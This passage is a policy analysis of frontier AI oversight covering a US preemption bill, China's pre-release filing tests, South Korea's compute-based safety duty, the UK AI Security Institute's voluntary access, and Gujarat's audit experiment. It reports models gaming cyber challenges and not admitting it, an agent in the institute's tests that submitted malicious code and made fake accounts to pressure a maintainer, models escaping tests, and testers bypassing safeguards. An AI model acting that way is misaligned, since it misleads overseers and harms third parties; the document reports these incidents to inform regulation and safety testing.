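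On the subjects it covers, the July bill is stricter than the state laws in most respects, and it would nearly meet Steinhauser's test if the government carried it out. The difficulty is that the bill doesn't delay preemption, so states would apparently lose these powers as soon as it passed, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. Preemption would also be permanent, whereas the June draft limited it to three years.

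Enforcement would depend heavily on whoever runs the Commerce Department. Very large developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take on a client. An administration that disliked the law could license nobody, and the states could not require outside assessments in the meantime. State attorneys general could still sue over other breaches, such as a missing framework, but not over a failure to hire an assessor, because that duty would not have started. A new administration can change course quickly, as happened when Biden's reporting order ended.

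Federal minimum standards that leave stricter state laws in force, as in the December bills, would avoid this problem. But companies would bear the cost of complying with the strictest state's law, and that state could in practice set the rules for the whole country. Cruz wants a federal standard to address what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork". Trump's officials have also sought preemption, so the president may not sign a bill without it.

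## China and South Korea: filing before release and a compute-based safety duty

Several of the bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would let the government block a model's release. China has had a working system of this kind since 2023. Before a company offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, it must file the service with the cyberspace authorities, who can withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with its answers. But the tests mostly check for content that Chinese law prohibits and barely cover the dangers that frontier testing is meant to find. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, addresses those dangers more directly. It imposes a safety duty on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but a company that neglects the duty risks a fine of only about $20,000.

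### Which services China's rules cover

China's system is based on Article 17 of its July 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. The article requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state, regardless of the company's size or the compute used to train its model.

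*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed public account of how this works. It draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, so some procedures may have changed since. The lawyers took Article 17 to cover all the usual chatbots and image generators, whether people use them through a website or a programming interface (API). Officials sometimes applied it to products for business customers too.

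China's filing requirement seems not to cover internal deployment, because a model used only by its developer's staff is not a service offered to the public. Whether it covers open-weight models is less clear. A company that runs its own model as a chatbot in China has to file it, but a company that only publishes the parameters for others to download may not be providing a service.

Article 17 refers to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for its filing procedure and does not mention approval. Those rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Clearance before release developed through official practice, and scholars have disagreed about what to call it. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance. The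 interviews support Sheehan's account for public-facing products, because officials test these products before launch and can keep them offline.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

A generative AI product in China needs two filings. The algorithm filing goes to the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial counterpart, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm filing is largely a formality.

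For the generative AI filing, the company first assesses its own service against a national standard. It then submits the assessment report with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that the provincial authority can test the model. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed had heard that the authorities outsource the testing.

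If officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains it and the officials test it again. A company cannot formally fail, but it can go through many rounds. Accounts differ on whether provincial offices do the testing themselves or mainly pass documents to Beijing, and practice may vary between provinces.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not those with applications still pending. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office. Once online, an app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026).

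### The pass marks

The current test standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's CSET, lists 31 types of risk and describes how to test for them.

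| What the assessor tests | Smallest question bank | Sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

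The 90% requirement applies to the model's own output, before any outside filter changes it, so a company cannot meet it just by putting a keyword filter in front of a badly trained model. The company must still keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and update the question banks at least monthly.

In the third test, a model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 sampled questions that it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, so a model that declined every question about Chinese politics would do well on the second test but fail the third.

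The standard also regulates the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors then check the filtered data for each medium, such as text or images. They review at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. They also check at least a tenth of the data with software, and 98% must pass. The company must repeat its safety assessment after an important update to the model.

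Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. This is close to the co-regulation proposed in Japan's 2024 draft law, and China's version is specific enough for an outsider to see what a pass means. However, the translators think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions when competition is fierce and models change quickly.

### What the tests measure

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven affect other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

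The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each other risk.

None of the 31 types covers a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Some questions might come close, since a request for help with a terrorist attack could fall under terrorism and a harmful recipe under danger to health. The standard also requires companies to check their models for backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs, which helps protect the models from attackers but doesn't measure what an attacker could do with them.

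The method would not suit frontier risks even if the list included them. A model can pass while giving up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults or factual errors, but a single usable set of instructions for a pathogen could be catastrophic. Answers to separate questions also do not show what an agent can do, so no bank of chat questions would have revealed that OpenAI's Astra could break into a browser.

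AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces the 2024 document on which the 2025 standard is based. That document had a clause on long-term risks, but the standard has no equivalent chapter. The binding rules therefore address frontier safety slightly less than before, while official guidance addresses it more.

### How many services have filed and how long it takes

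Filings have grown quickly. Cui Jia (2025) reports in China Daily that, according to the CAC, 64 services had been filed by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, and local offices had also registered 955 apps that use a filed model. The authorities cleared 133 services in September and October 2026.

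These numbers show that a state can review models before release without halting an industry. China's tests are standardised, which helps because provincial officials can put a set of questions to a chatbot and count the acceptable answers. Evaluating hacking ability, by contrast, takes scarce specialists and sometimes days of computer time for one task. The Chinese figures are therefore weak evidence that the EU or the United States could approve frontier models at a similar pace.

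Little reliable information exists about how long a company waits. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, says the algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days. The time for the generative AI filing is harder to predict because it depends on the number of rounds. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering reserving the full process for high-risk models. That August, the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

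Apple could not offer its AI features in China without clearance from the CAC, whereas foreign providers might ignore a request from the Japanese government. In *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, Tate (2026) reported in July that Apple would work with Baidu and Alibaba to offer the features there. Apple had launched them in the United States in October 2024, though regulation may not explain the whole delay. In November it completed another registration to bring the features to more devices, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026).

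### What happens to services that do not file

In September 2026 the CAC publicised ten recent enforcement cases, two of which involved AI services that had skipped the required security assessment. Xinhua's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Recent Enforcement Cases* (2026) does not name the companies. One company, in Sichuan, offered AI chat and images through a mini-program inside the WeChat app. It had also failed to label AI-generated content, and the authorities ordered it to take the program offline.

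The other company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that resold access to several developers' models. The local office warned it and required it to correct the problem and discipline the people responsible. No fine was reported for either company, but a provider loses all revenue from a service that is taken offline, which for a large developer would matter far more than California's $1 million penalty.

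The CAC also runs periodic enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one that began in April 2026, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, as Cui Shuang (2026) reported in *More Than 14,000 AI Products and 26,000 Accounts Dealt With*. That total covers rule-breaking AI products in general, not just unregistered services. It suggests that many products reach the public before officials find that they break the rules.

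### Frontier risks in Chinese guidance

China's main guidance on severe AI risks is a framework that the standards committee TC260 writes under the CAC's direction and has revised every year since 2024. The second version, in 2025, added discussion of the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it was not a binding regulatory document.

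TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that models have begun to improve themselves. It also asks whether the speed and direction of the technology might move beyond what people can predict and control. The framework includes principles for grading risks and an appendix on managing AI agents.

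This version is also guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), called it a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. Such use could give the guidance some practical force, particularly where a regulator already decides whether a service may launch. There is no public evidence yet that the CAC has held up a filing because a model was too capable in hacking or biology.

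Officials acknowledge part of the gap. In CCTV News' *What Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework Focuses On* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of models' safeguards. A researcher at a state institute described the intended system as combining company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

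Some of the technical work has begun. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. TC260 also made AI agent safety one of six priorities in its 2026 safety standards work, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A standard on agent testing could later become part of the filing process, as the 2024 technical document on chatbots did.

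Other evidence suggests slower change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that a revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new legal requirements. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and biological risks, and in October experts were circulating draft AI laws, according to *AI Safety in China*.

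For now, Chinese developers largely decide for themselves how to handle these risks. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two weeks is longer than many outside evaluators get, but the company set the period itself and could have chosen not to delay at all.

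### South Korea's duty for high-performance models

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The Act sets separate duties for generative AI, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI. The duties for generative AI mainly concern transparency. A system is high-impact because of how people use it, for example in healthcare, and high-performance because of the computing power behind it. A system that is both must meet both sets of requirements, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes.

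South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same as California's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes duties to manage risk and protect users throughout the system's life and to report on this work. Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks at each stage, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

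The Act's focus on a system's whole life is a strength in principle. Developers also send their results to the state, whereas California mainly requires publication. But the Act does not require a passing score, an outside evaluator or the ministry's permission to release a model. The ministry would have to judge from the developer's own account whether the developer had looked for the right dangers. When the Act took effect, IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* noted that the text gave little detail on the scope of the obligations and left much to the decree and the ministry's guidelines.

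At least one model probably meets the threshold by now. OpenAI has said it complies with California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold. But developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot draw up a reliable list.

The Act also applies to foreign companies. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that large foreign providers would need a representative in South Korea, as they do in the EU. But a representative cannot supply technical evidence that the developer declines to share, and the penalty for declining is small.

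### A fine of 30 million won, after a grace period

The largest administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,300), and there are no criminal penalties. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, which reproduces a news report, says the ministry first orders a company to correct a breach and fines it only if it ignores the order. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists failing to give users a required notice about AI as a separate ground for a fine, so the order may not always come first. For the frontier safety duty, the penalty seems to be indirect, as in Japan's plan, with a company fined for ignoring an order rather than for the breach itself.

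For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is about one millionth of that revenue. A single outside evaluation of a frontier model could easily cost more, so the fine gives a large developer almost no financial reason to comply.

The government has also postponed enforcement. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published for comment in November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Companies have therefore had to comply since January 2026, but under the ministry's policy none could be fined before 22 January 2027.

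Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the ministry also does not carry out fact-finding investigations during the grace period. The ministry runs a help desk and advises companies on whether the law covers them. The grace period is sensible for small businesses unsure whether a chatbot needs a label, but less so for the few companies that can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which already employ safety teams and lawyers. The ministry could end the grace period for those companies in January 2027 and continue it for everyone else, but officials have said only that they may extend it.

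### Could China's gate serve frontier safety?

A government that wanted both leverage over developers and a focus on severe risks might require clearance before release, as China does, but only for models above South Korea's compute threshold. Officials would then review a handful of developers instead of more than a thousand services, and could spend much longer on each model. China already requires clearance and has the offices to administer it, and Framework 3.0 gives it a list of dangers to test for.

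Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that government bodies with authority over AI in both China and the United States lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. The provincial offices would also have to change their methods, because an ordinary test account shows only how a model behaves with its safeguards on.

Holding China's review earlier would be harder still. It takes place when a company offers a service to the public, which is too late to catch a model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did, and it may not apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. A version for frontier models would have to begin during training or internal use. South Korea's duty already covers that period, but its ministry lacks the sanctions to make developers take the duty seriously and won't be able to use investigations for that purpose until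 2027 at the earliest.

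## The United Kingdom: government testing without a legal duty

Unlike South Korea, whose ministry can hardly enforce the country's safety duty, the United Kingdom has an experienced state tester, the AI Security Institute. But no law obliges developers to give the institute their models. The institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to new American models because the White House had asked developers to hold them back. Two months later, a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in how Britain handles AI safety.

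### How the institute gets access

The government set up the institute in November 2023, the month of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and developers agreed on testing before release. Leading developers have since let the institute test many of their models. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this.

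The AI Security Institute usually gets access to a model before its public release. It has no right to see a model that is still in training or that only the developer's staff use, even though the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now appear earlier, during development.

The government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet lists the main subjects of the institute's tests: cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The institute's cyber testers sometimes switch off some of a model's safety filters and connect the model to the open internet, so developers can give the institute much more access than an ordinary customer has.

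The institute publishes some evaluations itself and combines others into reports on general trends. Its findings on OpenAI's Astra also appeared in the company's system card. But the institute does not publish a list of the developers that cooperate. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

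That answer weakens the voluntary system. A company that refuses access pays no fine, so the main consequence is damage to its reputation, which it avoids if nobody finds out about the refusal.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first is "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. The second is a simulated attack with many steps, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

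The security blog AppSec Adventures (2026) summarises the results. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

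Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but not how reliably. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%.

Cheating can also distort such results, because a model that finds a shortcut may seem to have a skill it lacks. In July the AI Security Institute examined how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of its cyber challenges. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so testers have to monitor what the models do. A government that relied on developers' own scores would have to trust that someone had checked for cheating.

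### An incident in the institute's own tests

The institute's own testing has also gone wrong. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody suffered real-world harm, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

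The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later, which was quicker than OpenAI's disclosure of the hijacked German wiki. But the incident shows that state testing carries risks too. If Parliament compelled developers to hand over their most dangerous models, it would also need to decide how securely the institute must test them.

### What the findings changed

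Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, citing its parent department's annual report. Developers may not have fixed all of them.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards around ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some of these reports had led to engineering fixes. The institute had no legal power to require the fixes, so OpenAI made them voluntarily.

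The launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos shows the limits of non-binding advice. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer claimed that the institute had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer also claimed that Anthropic had released the models "regardless". The minister confirmed that the institute had tested them before launch.

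This critic's account does not establish that the release was reckless. Skilled testers can find some way around most models' safeguards, so the more important questions are how much effort that takes and whether the developer fixed the worst weaknesses before release. The public cannot check either. The institute could not have delayed the launch even if it had considered the remaining risk too high.

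### When developers held models back

Doubts about the institute's access to models go back to its first year. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* covers reports that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, to name any developer that had refused pre-release access, contrary to the Bletchley agreement.

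A clearer case came in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access.

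On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the institute would not get early access to the new models.

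The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. By then the three models had been on the market for almost three weeks, so any test the institute ran could no longer inform the decision to release them.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company was trying to hide a bad result. The episode is still awkward for the voluntary system, because the institute lost access after a decision in Washington that had little to do with how well the institute and the developers worked together.

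### The wider record of voluntary promises

Developers have promised governments many things besides access for the British institute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the first signatories made in 2023. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

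The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good reasons for not publishing. But governments and the public could not distinguish it from a company that had done nothing.

Compliance with the 2024 Seoul commitments is harder to assess because each company sets its own risk thresholds and judges its own results. A release therefore almost never counts as a clear breach of the promise to keep risks below those thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and most of the 16 original signatories have.

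Britain once planned to turn such promises into law, as the EU and California have partly done. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a bill that would have made the existing commitments binding and turned the government's AI institute into an arm's-length body. Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety in November 2026.

### The committee's ten gaps

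The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026. It heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the institute and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request to meet the institute had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

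The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute's work but stresses that it is not a regulator. The committee found that Britain lacks:

1. definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk
2. statutory powers of access to models
3. independent verification of safety claims
4. sufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment
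5. evidence of safety before release
6. mandatory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. sufficient safeguards for releases that cannot be undone
9. adequate liability and redress
10. sufficient protection for whistleblowers.

Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, as events in September had just shown. A statutory right of access would have to specify terms such as which version the institute can test and for how long. Otherwise, a developer could comply by offering a heavily filtered version for two days, and the institute would learn little about what an attacker could do.

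The institute can test a model's abilities, but many safety claims concern what happens inside the company, such as how staff monitor agents or protect weights. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, and an official verifier with a right to the full text could judge whether they do without publishing it.

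**Evidence before release.** British law does not require developers to produce anything like the EU's model report or California's transparency report. No test can prove that a model is safe, so a law requiring the "safety-proof evidence" the committee refers to would have to define how much evidence is enough. To do that, Parliament would also have to close the first gap by defining acceptable risk.

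**Incident reporting.** The UK has no frontier AI law to require a developer to tell the government if its agents break into a British company's systems. The committee is assessing whether protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help. Rules written for cyberattacks could cover the break-in, but might not cover a model that deceives its developer or nearly escapes a test, since those incidents may not affect any outside system.

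**Stopping a deployment.** The committee noted that nothing now guarantees action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when testers find harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A separate regulator would let researchers at the government's testing institute keep advising developers without having to punish them, though developers would know that the findings could reach a regulator that might penalise them.

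The committee does not expect legislation on developers to be enough. It also proposes a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for people who misuse models and an international convention. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

### Where the government stands

The government has moved towards the committee's position without promising a law. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Byrne that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". Three weeks later the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with companies on best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

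On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a committee of senior MPs four principles for the global talks he plans during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham wants people to keep control of AI at every level, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside their companies. His fourth principle is that AI should serve good purposes and that powerful models should be kept from people who would misuse them.

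Burnham was responding partly to a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He said people at the leading developers had also told him intervention was needed. But he called the principles the start of a conversation, and they create no duties.

### Would compulsion make developers share less?

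The first argument for voluntary access is that developers may share more with an institute they trust. A developer that sees the institute as a research partner may give it an early version of a model, remove the safeguards and lend it engineers to explain odd results. If the findings could lead to a ban, the company's lawyers would want to decide what to hand over, and might offer only what the law required. The institute can also change its tests in weeks, while Parliament may take years to amend a statute.

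The institute's record partly supports the argument about trust. Without any powers, it has tested dozens of models and persuaded OpenAI to fix weaknesses. But its access failed when American officials objected, despite the trust between the institute and the developers.

Although the argument about speed is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, it does little to justify rejecting a right of access. Parliament could require developers to provide a model while letting the institute choose the tests.

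Britain has never compelled companies to share information, so it is harder to judge whether they would share less if it did. In the EU, the threat of fines did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from answering the Commission's questions, though outsiders cannot tell whether they became more guarded. In Japan, where the duty to cooperate carried no penalty, some companies did not cooperate.

Britain could keep the current arrangement for developers that cooperate and compel only those that refuse. It could also promise not to fine a company solely for a weakness found in a voluntary test, as long as the company fixed it. In the meantime, the government could name the developers that refuse access, as MPs asked in 2024, without needing a new law.

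A British access law would not bind the White House. If American officials again told a company to hold a model back, the company would face conflicting demands and might respond by launching everywhere except Britain. British users would then not have the model, but attackers abroad could still use it against British hospitals and banks.

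## What enforcement of similar duties has achieved outside frontier AI

No government has enforced duties on frontier developers for long enough to show whether those duties make models safer. The best evidence comes from older laws that make companies test, audit or report in other areas, such as factory pollution, hiring software, social media and medicines. Only an experiment with pollution auditors in India clearly shows cause and effect. The rest describes how companies behaved under a law but lacks a good comparison with how they would have behaved without it.

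Four features of a law affect whether companies have a reason to comply: the chance that someone detects a breach, the size of the penalty, who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the authority can keep a product off the market. The chance of detection and the size of the penalty determine the expected fine, as in the calculation for Japan's plan. A lenient auditor lowers the chance of detection. The power to withhold market access acts like a very large penalty imposed before the company earns anything from the product.

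### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will under Illinois's law. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

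The rules appeared strict as written. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. It could also close a factory that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

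- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it would usually cost to take the required samples.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
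- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The researchers also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system and found that the audits had been unreliable. Auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of factories, but the repeat readings showed levels above it at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

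The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories. It was about half as large when the researchers limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings.

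Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the board reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. These penalties were a credible threat, because the board had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the board had ignored them.

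Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the results are good evidence that the new system caused the improvement. But they tested the four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. The pollution auditors reported jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a factory could still bribe an auditor who received a higher official fee. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL.

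Illinois's audit law resembles the system that failed, because an auditor will want the developer to hire it again next year. A state could instead collect audit fees from developers, assign auditors from an approved list and have a second team repeat some of the work. Repeating a test would be easier in one respect than it is at a factory, where emissions change from day to day, because the second team can use exactly the same version of a model.

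Auditors of AI developers would be harder to judge than pollution auditors, who measure in standard units against legal limits. An Illinois auditor has to decide whether a company "substantially complied" with its own promises. If two teams get different scores from a model, the team with the lower score may be less skilled at drawing out the model's abilities rather than less honest. A bonus for matching results could encourage both teams to run the same superficial tests.

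The chance of catching a dishonest auditor also depends on how many clients it has. If an auditor falsifies results for ten factories, each with an independent 20% chance of a repeat reading, the chance that none is checked is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At the same rate, an auditor that falsifies results for a single AI developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a check. Because there are so few frontier developers, the authority would need to recheck part of every audit.

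### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Independent auditors do not help if a company never submits an audit. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group did not submit one, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Factories that did not submit usually claimed the requirement did not apply to them. The same problem has undermined New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023.

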